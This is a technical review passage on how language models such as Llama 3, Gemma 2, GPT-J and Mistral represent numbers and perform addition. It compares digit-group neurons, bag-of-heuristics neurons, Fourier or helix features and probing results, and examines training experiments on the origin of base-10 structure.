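Most of the failed swaps in the 70B model left the answer unchanged, so the low rates are only weak evidence against digit groups there. Swapping the tens group during addition lowered the original answer's probability by 29 percentage points on average, and 18 of those points went to the predicted hybrid. That is 62% of the lost probability, compared with 40% in the 8B model. The swap therefore has a smaller effect in the larger model, but one that is at least as specific.

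The swap isn't perfectly specific in either model. Swapping the units group in Llama 3 8B raised the predicted answer by 31 points, but it also raised the answer with both the tens and the units digit from the other problem by 11. The original answer lost 79 points, and about 30 of these went to numbers with at least one digit from neither answer, so the swap often disturbed the calculation as well as redirecting it.

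Gemma 2 9B gave different results because it writes the hundreds digit first and can compute the others later. When it was about to write the hundreds digit, the hundreds group made up 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer from 28 on. The tens group was large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank sharply, and there was no units group. The researchers suggest that the tens group may check for a carry. Swapping the hundreds group raised the probability of the other problem's hundreds digit by about 90 percentage points, but they call this result somewhat trivial because the swap replaced most of the neurons.

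### What happens to the carry

Without carries, each column is a separate problem. To see what happens when columns interact, the researchers ran 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units group's activations with those from 347 + 415, where the units column is 7 + 5 = 12. If the group passed on both a carry and a digit, the answer should be 582, the correct result for 347 + 235. If it passed on only the digit, the answer should be 572.

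The probability of answers like 572, which leave out the carry, rose most, and that of answers with the carry rose much less. The same happened one column further left. With the tens activations from 347 + 482, the model favoured 528 over 628, the answer with the carry. The swapped digit changed, but the digit to its left usually did not adjust. The researchers conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

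However, they chose the groups using only problems without carries, which made this result likely. A neuron that activates when the units add up to 10 or more would have stayed inactive on those problems, so it would not have stood out as sensitive to the units digits. The test therefore shows that the selected neurons are not enough to pass on a carry, but gives little evidence about where the model computes it. It does show that the tens digit does not simply depend on the output of the units group, as it would in column addition on paper. The model may instead work out the carry from the operands, in parallel with the digits.

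### Groups that contain most of the neurons

In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of the roughly 14,000 MLP neurons in each layer belong to at least one of the three digit groups for addition. A swap can therefore replace thousands of activations in each of ten layers.

Swapping each group of neurons mainly changed that group's digit, which the size of the groups can't explain. Thousands of randomly chosen neurons would have carried information about all three digits, so swapping them would have pushed the answer towards the other problem's whole result. Sorting the neurons by Fisher score therefore did separate the digits to some extent. But a neuron whose activity follows a digit doesn't necessarily contribute to the answer. Many of the 60% may have no effect on it, and a much smaller number may be responsible for the change.

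The separation between the groups is also less certain than the reported overlap of less than 2% of their neurons suggests. That figure is for thresholds of 0.7 and above, but the best thresholds for units and tens in Llama 3 8B were lower.

Other experiments suggest that addition relies mostly on far fewer neurons. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B (0.2% of that layer's MLP) that write to the part of the hidden state holding the sum. Switching them off reduced accuracy on adding numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other MLP neurons reduced it only to 86%. They sorted the 28 neurons by the period at which their activity repeats as the sum grows, not by digit position.

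### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also found that a small share of neurons is enough for arithmetic, but they drew a different conclusion about how models add. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, using problems whose operands and answers are single tokens. To find the important neurons, they replaced each neuron's activation with its value from another problem and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) reproduced most of the model's performance on problems it normally gets right.

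Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each of these neurons is active. One of them responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder, or when an operand falls within a certain range. An automatic procedure compared the important neurons with a list of such rules and matched 91% of them to at least one. On this account, each neuron adds a little support to every answer that fits its rule, and the correct answer receives the most support overall without any single neuron computing it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

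One test of this idea switched off all neurons that follow a given rule. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applies fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and by less on other problems. It did not fall to zero, partly because several rules support each answer. A second test used the operands and the correct answer to predict which neurons a particular problem would need. Switching those off lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons that follow other rules.

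The bag of heuristics can also fail when no digit is damaged. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

This account overlaps with the digit groups because some of its rules depend on only one digit. Whether the result is even, or what remainder it leaves after division by 5, depends only on the units digit. A rule for results from 900 to 999 is the same as a rule for a hundreds digit of 9. *Modular Arithmetic* includes a small check of this overlap, using the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores in each digit group and layer of Llama 3 8B. One neuron that responds to even results was in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. The paper suggests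 that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit groups.

That works only for some of the rules. Whether a result falls between 150 and 180 depends on both its hundreds and tens digits, so a neuron that follows this rule doesn't fit into either group. A neuron for results between 280 and 320 would be even harder to place, since the hundreds digit changes within its range. Such neurons respond to a number's size, and the size of a sum already includes any carries.

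The two accounts also differ on how organised the process is. In a pure bag of heuristics, each neuron supports its answers independently, and the neurons need not fall into groups by digit. The swaps show that grouping them by digit partly works, which would not be expected if they implemented unrelated rules. But the swaps succeed in only a third or half of cases, so the model is far from having three independent circuits, one for each digit. Nikankin and colleagues note that their conclusions might not hold for single-digit tokenizers, since the algorithms people use depend on having separate digits.

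### Approximate size and an exact last digit

*Modular Arithmetic* also discusses work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who described two parallel pathways for addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other determines its units digit. For 36 + 59, the first gives around 92, and the second uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a units digit of 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

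This procedure needs no separate carry step. The units pathway only has to compute the 5 in 15, because the estimate of the sum's size already includes the extra ten. As long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the last digit identifies the right number.

All three accounts include neurons or features that deal with the units digit alone, but they disagree about the tens digit. In the two-pathway account, the tens digit of 95 is a by-product of the size estimate, whereas *Modular Arithmetic* describes neurons that produce it separately. In both Llama models, the tens group had the lowest flip rates for addition and for subtraction, which would make sense if the tens digit also depended on something outside that group. Similarly, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that many individual neurons distinguished sums by their tens digit, but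 their patterns were noisier than those of the units-digit neurons. The paper suggests that the tens-digit neurons may be approximating the whole sum instead.

A size estimate can't account for all of the tens results, however. Replacing the activations of the tens group in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the answer with only a new tens digit by 23 points, but raised that of the answer with both a new tens and a new hundreds digit by fewer than 5. If the group held only the size of the sum, the hundreds digit should often have changed too. The difference from Claude may come from the models or from the problems, since a rough estimate narrows down the answer more with two-digit numbers than with three-digit ones.

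The hundreds group is harder to interpret because the hundreds digit of a three-digit number is also a rough measure of its size. Either a digit group or a size pathway could equally well explain a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999, or a swap that changes only the hundreds digit.

Feucht and colleagues found a case in which the model sometimes got the hundreds digit wrong but the other digits right. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which month is six months after August, the eighth month, and copied the part of the hidden state that holds the result into unrelated addition problems. The model often answered 14, which is 6 + 8, but sometimes 114. Across all such month questions, more than 60% of the answers were either the expected sum or that sum plus 100. If the copied part had held only the sum's size, the model should have confused 14 with 13 or 15, not with 114.

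## Separate digits or overlapping periodic features

Levy and Geva's probes assume that each digit has its own circle with ten positions, but a different structure could have produced the same results. The model might place numbers on a circle that repeats every 100, with consecutive numbers 3.6 degrees apart. On that circle, 375 lies halfway between 370 and 380, whereas a circle for the tens digit alone puts every number from 370 to 379 at the same point.

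The two descriptions are identical for the units digit, because it repeats exactly every 10 numbers. They differ for the tens and hundreds, which matters for addition. On the smooth circle that repeats every 100 numbers, 47 is at 169.2 degrees and 55 is at 198. Adding the angles gives one full turn plus 7.2 degrees, which is the position of 02, the last two digits of 102. This result already includes the carry from the units. On a separate circle for the tens digit, 4 + 5 gives 9, and the model has to add the carry from 7 + 5 some other way.

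### Numbers as sums of waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, described addition in terms of waves. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260, then converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into scores for the possible answers. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers close to the answer, while others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by a number such as 2. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers. Adding up only the five strongest waves in the final scores still gave 108 the highest score.

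In this account, waves with long periods give the answer's approximate size, and waves with periods of about 10 or less pick out the exact number. No separate component represents the tens digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the hidden state of a number $a$:

$$h_a = C\,[a,\ \cos(2\pi a/T_1),\ \sin(2\pi a/T_1),\ \dots,\ \cos(2\pi a/T_k),\ \sin(2\pi a/T_k)]^\top.$$

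The matrix $C$ is fitted to the model's hidden states, and the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair describes a circle, and the first term adds a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so the whole structure is called a generalised helix.

They tested it on sums of two numbers below 100. While GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, worked on one problem, they replaced the hidden state of the first operand with the fitted helix for a different number and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. Inserting the real hidden state raised it by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, but a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

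This is better causal evidence than Levy and Geva's edit, because the fitted state replaces the original entirely and the model still does most of the calculation. But it doesn't show that the period-100 circle is smooth. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose that period partly because people write numbers in base 10, and they themselves describe decimal digits as a generalised helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

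### Why the probe and the flip would work on smooth waves

Suppose a hidden state contains only smooth circles, and a researcher trains a circular probe for the tens digit. Write a number's last two digits as $10t + u$, where $t$ is the tens digit and $u$ the units digit. On the period-100 circle the number is at

$$3.6^\circ \times (10t + u) = 36^\circ t + 3.6^\circ u,$$

while the probe's target is $36^\circ t$. The probe has to apply the same linear map to every number, so it can't remove a different excess for each units digit. If all pairs of digits are equally common, the least-squares solution turns every point back by the average excess, which is $3.6^\circ \times 4.5 = 16.2^\circ$. (It also shrinks the circle by 1.6%, which doesn't affect the angle.) Dividing the remaining angle by 36 degrees gives the estimate

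$$\hat{t} = t + \frac{u - 4.5}{10}.$$

The second term's magnitude is at most 0.45, so the estimate always rounds to $t$. The hundreds digit works the same way on a period-1000 circle, where the largest error is 0.495. A probe could therefore score 100% on a model that stores no separate tens or hundreds digit, if there is little noise.

Comparing bases also doesn't show whether a model uses separate digits or overlapping periodic features. Reading a number in base 9 requires features with periods of 9, 81 and 729, so base-9 readout would fail on a model with periods of 10, 100 and 1000, just as it would on a model with separate decimal digits.

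A spectrum with a peak at period 100 is also poor evidence against separate digits. If a hidden state contained a true ten-position circle for the tens digit, 97% of the circle's Fourier power would be at period 100. The next largest components, at periods of about 11.1 and 9.1, would have only about 1% each. *Convergent Evolution* also proves that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a probe to read the corresponding remainder.

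Levy and Geva's half-turn edit should also work on smooth waves. Half a turn on the period-100 circle shifts the number by 50, which changes the tens digit by 5 and leaves the units digit unchanged. After the edit, the state for 375 would indicate a number ending in 25. The nearest such numbers are 325, the intended answer, and 425. Both are 50 away from 375, so a slower wave that still encodes 375 would not make either more likely. With separate digits, the hundreds digit would stay at 3. So 325 fits both accounts, but frequent answers of 425 would point to smooth waves.

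### Measuring the drift

A direct test would measure whether the angle on the tens circle drifts as the units digit goes from 0 to 9. The table gives the predicted angles after the probe's constant rotation.

| Number | Smooth circle | Separate tens digit | Digit read in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 235.8° | 252° | 7 |
| 375 | 253.8° | 252° | 7 |
| 379 | 268.2° | 252° | 7 |
| 380 | 271.8° | 288° | 8 |

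If the model uses a smooth circle with a period of 100, the angle increases steadily by 3.6 degrees per number. If it uses separate digits, the angle stays flat within each group of ten and jumps by 36 degrees at the next. A slope between 0 and 3.6 degrees per number within each group would suggest a mixture. The angle has to be measured on numbers that weren't used to train the probe.

No published work appears to report this measurement. Levy and Geva's circular plot of the tens digits averages over all units digits, which removes any drift across them. The probes' mistakes would also help distinguish the two accounts. On a smooth circle, numbers ending in 0 or 9 are only 1.8 degrees from the boundary with a neighboring tens digit, so errors in the tens digit should be concentrated in those numbers. If the digits are represented separately, these errors should not depend on the units digit.

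The closest existing experiment is a continuity test by Kantamneni and Tegmark. They fitted a helix with period 100 to GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers from 0 to 99, leaving out those that end in 3, and then checked where the missing numbers fell. Each was roughly where a smooth curve would put it, with 93 between 89 and 95. This is only weak evidence for the smooth circle, because the numbers below 100 go round it only once. The angle therefore gives the same information as the number's size, and any gradual measure of size could produce the same smooth order. In the fit, the period-100 sine and the straight line do point in similar directions. A stronger test would check whether the pattern repeats from 100 to 199 and from 200 to 299. GPT-J may not be the right model for it, because the main direction of variation in its number states jumps at 100.

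Levy and Geva's scores allow a rough check on whether the model represents the hundreds digit separately. Their base-1000 probe fits a circle of period 1000, the wave that would have to supply the hundreds digit if the model had no separate one. In Mistral 7B, this probe gave the exact number only about 1% of the time. If its errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation must be around 14 degrees, or 40 numbers, and a hundreds digit read from that position would be wrong about 30% of the time. But the base-10 probes recovered the entire number in 92% of cases, so they misread the hundreds digit in at most 8%. The estimate is crude, partly because the base-1000 score also depends on reading the thousands correctly. Still, it suggests that the hidden state contains a more precise signal for the hundreds digit than a single wave of period 1000. That signal could be a real digit, or several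 shorter waves that together approximate one.

### Features that separate digits cannot supply

The strongest evidence for periodic features comes from periods that don't correspond to any single digit. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B for every period up to 150, using the hidden state from which the model outputs a sum. They found clear signals at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Signals at longer periods were also strong but spread across neighbouring periods, as one would expect from any slowly changing quantity.

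The next table gives the largest share of each wave's variation that a linear probe could recover if the hidden state held only separate digits. The calculation favors the digit code by allowing any function of each digit, not just a position on a circle.

| Period | Share recoverable from separate digits |
|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 97% |

Period 20 is the most informative period for distinguishing separate digits from overlapping periodic features, because a feature that repeats every 20 numbers depends jointly on the units digit and on whether the tens digit is odd or even. Feucht and colleagues also found neurons whose activity repeats every 20 as the sum grows, and these neurons write to the directions that the period-20 probe reads. Such neurons would have no obvious use in a model that worked strictly digit by digit.

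Period 2 is a smaller problem for the digit account. Odd and even digits alternate around a ten-position circle, so no linear map from the circle can separate them. The model must therefore have at least one feature for the units digit besides the circle.

The case for separate digits rests more on interventions. One example comes from *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024), although that paper argues that models encode a number's value. Mistral 7B reads 5678 + 1234 one digit at a time, and its hidden state at the 6 contains information about the value so far, 56. Zhu and colleagues replaced this state at layer 8 with the state from the same position in 9999, where the value so far is 99. If the model used that value, it should have answered 11212, which is 9978 + 1234. It answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. The swap changed only the digit at that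 position, and swaps at the other three positions had the same effect. This is clear evidence that the model uses digits, but Mistral 7B also receives each digit as a separate token.

*Modular Arithmetic* reports digit-group swaps in models with three-digit tokens, but these don't rule out smooth waves. The tens digit determines 97% of the variation in a period-100 wave, so a neuron that follows the wave could easily have qualified for the tens group. Yan's edits don't fit either account well, because the directions for an answer's tens digit rotated with the hundreds digit, whereas the smooth circle predicts that they shift gradually with the units digit.

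### Approximate size

A hidden state can also contain a number's size as a single quantity. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 and Mistral models to predict the logarithms of numbers with 2 to 10 digits. The predictions correlated very closely with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the correct number.

The high correlation is less impressive because the numbers span nine orders of magnitude. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, the number of digits alone explains about 99% of the variation in their logarithms. In the earliest layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions cluster by length, and they become more precise in the middle layers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes a similar contrast in Mistral 7B, where linear probes explained over 99.8% of the variation for numbers in artificial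 prompts but only 51% for numbers in scientific papers.

The best causal evidence for a size code comes from Zhu and colleagues, who pushed Mistral's hidden states along the probe's direction in six consecutive layers. The model then gave a larger answer in up to 73% of cases. Any increase counted as a success, so the experiment shows that the direction affects the answer's size, but not that it encodes an exact value.

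*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* found that a clear pattern in the hidden states can have little effect on a model's answer. In all the later layers of the 7-to-8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral models it covers, distances between hidden states followed the logarithm of a number's size better than the size itself. But changing the size direction in those layers affected comparisons between numbers only 1.2 times as much as changing random directions. The ratio was 4.1 in early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest.

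A size code alone would be too imprecise for exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's hidden states for 0 to 99, and it explained 99.7% of the variation. When they added numbers by adding positions on this line, fewer than 20% of sums below 100 were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

### Similarity as strings

Models also seem to treat numbers partly as strings of characters. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the difference between the numbers on a logarithmic scale and with edit distance, which is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The edit distance between 100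 and 200, for example, is 1.

On average, logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and both together explained 73%. The share for edit distance fell to 16% when the models were told that the inputs were integers and rose to 31% when they were told that the inputs were strings. Marjieh and colleagues also trained probes that predicted both distances from hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports a stronger bias in models that convert whole texts into vectors for search. Their similarity scores for numbers followed shared characters more closely than numerical distance.

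This similarity need not come from a separate code. A digit code would produce much of it, because two three-digit numbers with the same digits in two positions would match in two of the code's three positions. Pairs such as 912 and 129 could distinguish the two explanations. They differ in every position, but their edit distance is only 2, because moving the 9 from the front to the end turns 912 into 129.

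### Why changing one code may not change the answer

If the model encodes a number in several ways, editing one code leaves the others representing the original number. To see how much this can matter, suppose, as a simplification following Zhou and colleagues, that each wave adds to the score of every possible answer, from 1 for the number it encodes down to −1 for numbers half a period away. The hidden state of 375 has equally strong waves with periods 10, 20 and 100, and an edit shifts the period-100 wave by half a period.

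| Possible answer | Period 10 | Period 20 | Edited period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 (original) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 325 (intended) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 335 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 2.81 |
| 315 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 2.81 |

The intended answer, 325, scores no higher than the original, 375, and the highest-scoring answers differ from 325 by one in the tens digit. Such near misses were common in Levy and Geva's experiment. In this calculation, the period-20 wave causes the error, because 325 and 375 are two and a half of its periods apart. 325 would score highest if that wave were removed, but with it present, the edited wave would have to be more than ten times as strong as the others.

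This may partly explain why Levy and Geva had to amplify their edit so much, although nobody has shown that Llama 3 8B has a period-20 feature in its input numbers at layer 3. It can't be the whole explanation, because then their factor of 19 should have made most edits succeed.

Editing several waves together doesn't fully solve the problem. Feucht and colleagues' amplified edits changed up to six periods at once, but the results still varied from prompt to prompt. The edits could steer the model to most target months when the question was about seven months after January, but largely failed when it was about three.

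## Where the base-10 structure comes from

A model's most prominent number features repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 7 or 12, whether the model stores separate digits or overlapping waves. Levy and Geva presume that this pattern comes from the training text, because people write numbers in base 10 and the digits are often useful to a model. *Convergent Evolution* tests explanations of this kind by training models on altered text and on arithmetic alone.

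### Peaks in the spectrum

The study looks at the embeddings of the 1,000 number tokens in a three-digit tokenizer. To find the periods in them, the researchers used a discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves:

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \mathbf{e}(n)\, e^{-2\pi i \nu n}.$$

Here $\mathbf{e}(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$, $N$ is 1000, and $\nu$ is the frequency. The power $\|F_\nu\|^2$ is large when the embeddings have a strong component with period $1/\nu$.

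All the language models in the comparison had sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The comparison covered Transformers such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, models with other architectures such as Mamba, and two older methods, GloVe and FastText, that learn one fixed vector per word. Štefánik and colleagues likewise found that number embeddings are highly consistent across models. (OLMo 2 32B, in which Kadlčík and colleagues saw little of the wave pattern, was not in the comparison.)

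The researchers found the same peaks without using a model, when they replaced each number's embedding with its frequency in the training text and got a similar spectrum. This is probably because people prefer round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. In their statistical model, multiples of 10 are about 12 times as frequent as other numbers, after controlling for size and other kinds of roundness.

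A row of spikes at every tenth number has a spectrum with equally strong peaks at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. So rounding to tens is enough to produce the peaks at 2 and 5, without any preference for even numbers or multiples of 5.

### A peak does not make the last digit readable

A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read $n \bmod 10$, the last digit, from the embedding. The researchers trained probes to sort unseen numbers by their remainder modulo $T$ and scored them with Cohen's kappa:

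$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

Expressed as a percentage, $\kappa$ is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. For the last digit, a $\kappa$ of 50 means 55% accuracy.

The paper's main theorem relates this test to the spectrum. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \|F_{\ell/T}\|^2.$$

If the embeddings have no power at period $T$ ($\Phi_T = 0$), no linear probe can read $n \bmod T$ better than chance. But high power doesn't guarantee that a probe can. For any $T \geq 2$, any $C > 0$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there are embeddings with $\Phi_T > C$ on which no linear classifier has an accuracy above $1/T + \varepsilon$.

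A nonzero $\Phi_T$ is necessary because $\Phi_T/N$ equals the variance between the averages of the $T$ groups, so if $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the groups have the same average. This rules out only probes that depend on differences between averages, such as the logistic regression in the study. For example, if the even numbers were at 0 and the odd numbers were split equally between −1 and 1, both groups would average 0, but a boundary at 0.5 could still classify three quarters of the numbers correctly.

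To show that power isn't sufficient, the proof uses an embedding with a single dimension:

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm.$$

For $T = 10$, $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the rest of the number, so 375 has $r = 5$ and $m = 37$. Every last digit occurs with the same values of $m$, so $B$ moves all ten averages by the same amount and the power $\Phi_{10}$ depends only on $A$. But $B$ does affect whether a probe can read the last digit. The table shows positions for $A = 5$.

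| Number | Position with $B = 0.03$ | Position with $B = 31$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.0 | 25 |
| 374 | 21.1 | 1167 |
| 375 | 26.1 | 1172 |
| 376 | 31.1 | 1177 |
| 995 | 28.0 | 3094 |

With $B = 0.03$, all the numbers ending in 5, and no others, lie between 25 and 28. With $B = 31$, they are scattered between 25 and 3094. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten stretches, and any long stretch contains all ten last digits about equally often, so the best possible accuracy is about 11%.

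The formula for $B = 31$ can also be written as $3.1n + 1.9r$, which is a number line with a small sawtooth on top. A value code with a slight decimal ripple could thus have a peak at period 10 and still not reveal the last digit to a linear probe. (With $B = 50$ the formula is simply $5n$. This has the same $\Phi_{10}$ but no visible peak, since the theorem is about power and a peak is power that stands out from its neighbours.)

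### What models learn from the text

The researchers then trained Transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using the Llama 3 tokenizer. They kept the architecture fixed and restricted what each model could learn about numbers. All the models in the table had similar peaks.

| Training condition | $\kappa$ for the last digit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
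| Original text | 85.4 | 86.9% |
| At most 8 number tokens visible to one another | 77.2 | 79.5% |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 74.8% |
| At most 2 number tokens visible to one another | 53.0 | 57.7% |
| Number tokens cannot see one another | 45.0 | 50.5% |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 | 46.5% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 | 35.9% |
| Numbers resampled at random | about 0 | about 10% |

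Resampling replaces every number token with a random draw from the overall frequencies. The token 100 stays much more common than 101, but numbers no longer have any connection to their sentences or to each other. The peaks remain after resampling, but the probe's accuracy falls to chance, so frequency alone can explain the peaks but not why a probe can read the last digit.

Swapping keeps every word in place and replaces the numbers with a run of consecutive number tokens from elsewhere in the corpus. This can preserve a list such as 11, 12, 13, but it breaks the link between a number and the words around it. The remaining $\kappa$ of 28.8 must come from the way numbers follow one another.

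The condition with isolated number tokens tests the opposite case. It leaves the text unchanged but splits it into segments with one number token each, and the model cannot attend across the boundaries. A $\kappa$ of 45.0 shows that the surrounding words carry a good deal of information about the last digit. The drop from 85.4 isn't entirely due to losing access to the other numbers, because the boundaries also shorten the text around each number and separate the tokens of long numbers.

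The study doesn't identify which words contribute to the base-10 structure. Ordinals are one plausible source, since their suffixes usually depend on the last digit, as in 371st, 372nd and 373rd. This would fit the result for two-token windows, where the model predicts each token from only the one before it. But ordinals can't distinguish a 6 from an 8, because both take "th".

These differences may matter for arithmetic. When the researchers trained two of the models further on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the model first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with resampled numbers. But resampling removes almost everything a model could learn about numbers from text, so the advantage doesn't necessarily come from the readable last digit.

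Not every kind of network learns a readable last digit from the same text. An LSTM, an older recurrent network that reads tokens in order and passes a summary forward, had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its $\kappa$ was near zero. Numbers with the same last digit also varied widely along the directions that carried its periodic signal. Two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, reached $\kappa$ values of 77.8 and 76.7.

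The LSTM was trained with a different optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) from the runs in the table. A fairer comparison is the Transformer trained with the LSTM's optimizer, which scored 72.1. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input rather than replace it, raised the LSTM's $\kappa$ to 39. The obstacle was therefore at least partly the design of the network, not a lack of information in the text. Even word2vec, a simple method that learns word vectors from nearby words, reached 29.3.

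### Learning from addition alone

A model can also acquire the structure without any ordinary text. The researchers trained Transformers of the same size from scratch on problems of the form $a + b = c$. With numbers of up to nine digits, which take up to three tokens each, $\kappa$ was nearly perfect for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When the operands and the sum were all below 1000, so that each was a single token, $\kappa$ stayed near chance. In that case, the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the random starting point. With one optimizer, one run learned to solve new problems and another never did.

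The explanation in *Convergent Evolution* is that a sum spread over several tokens has to wrap around at 1000. If $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ are the three-digit groups at position $i$, and $\gamma_i$ is the incoming carry, then

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000.$$

In 123,750 + 456,480 = 580,230, the lowest groups add up to 1230, but the model has to output 230 and carry 1, so it must treat 1230 and 230 alike when it chooses the token. A wave with period 10 is at the same point in its cycle for both numbers, because 1000 is a whole number of its periods, while a wave with period 7 is not. The models use the same embedding table for input and output tokens, so whatever helps them output the right token also shapes the embeddings. When every sum is below 1000, no sum carries into the next group, and the model can use a number line or some arbitrary arrangement instead.

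This explains why the useful periods divide 1000, but not why 2, 5 and 10 stand out, since 8, 25 and 125 divide 1000 too. The way the tokenizer groups digits may be part of the reason. If it starts from the left, as Llama 3's does, the last token of a four-digit sum is the units digit alone. For two four-digit operands, the model then has to calculate a sum modulo 10 directly.

The researchers also trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The models developed the structure when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it made most of these numbers single tokens. This supports the researchers' explanation, although the second tokenizer also requires a far larger vocabulary, in which each token occurs much less often.

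A model trained to write a sum as a single token can still represent the sum's separate digits in its later layers. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small four-layer Transformers on three-digit addition from ten random starting points. They varied the tokenization of the operands and the answer independently, and found that the answer's tokenization mattered most. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, while those that wrote it as one token did not. But in the most accurate single-token models, linear probes could recover all three digits of the answer from the last layer at the equals sign.

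*Convergent Evolution* tested only the embeddings of its addition models, so the two results are compatible. A model may have no decimal pattern in its embeddings and still compute digits when it needs them for an answer. The digit-by-digit models, which wrote the units first, represented only the units digit at the equals sign. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a model computes what its next token requires and is under no direct pressure to compute more.

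### Why 2 and 5 appear alongside 10

Because 2 and 5 have no common factor, each remainder modulo 10 corresponds to exactly one pair of remainders modulo 2 and 5. For example, 7 corresponds to (1, 2) and 8 to (0, 3). Adding the remainders separately gives (1, 0), the pair for 5, which is the last digit of 7 + 8 = 15. A model can therefore find the last digit of a sum by solving two smaller problems, addition modulo 2 and addition modulo 5. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes digits arranged this way in a small multiplication model.

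*Convergent Evolution* tests whether the numeral system determines the periods by training models on six-digit addition in three bases. In base 10, probes could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly. In base 15, they could read them modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, they stayed at chance, and the peaks lay at arbitrary frequencies. The periods therefore come from the base of the numerals, not from addition itself. The paper explains the failure in base 16 by noting that $16 = 2^4$ has no factors that would split the problem into independent parts.

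That explanation of the base-16 run is incomplete. In base 16, as in base 10, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether its operands are odd or even, so the model could still have learned remainders modulo 2. Other models have learned such remainders in bases that are powers of 2. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small Transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two integers, and the divisors they learned depended on the base. With numbers written in base 2, the model learned the answers 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. With base 10, it learned products of powers of 2 and 5, but answered 1 when the correct answer was 3.

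The structure also depends on the task. In *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025), models were trained to predict distant steps in the Collatz sequence, where the rule for the next number depends on whether the current one is odd or even. The models learned groups of numbers with the same remainder modulo powers of 2, whatever base the numbers were written in. The base can still affect how easily a model learns. According to *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), models learned to divide by 3 from about one-seventh as many training integers when the base was divisible by 3.

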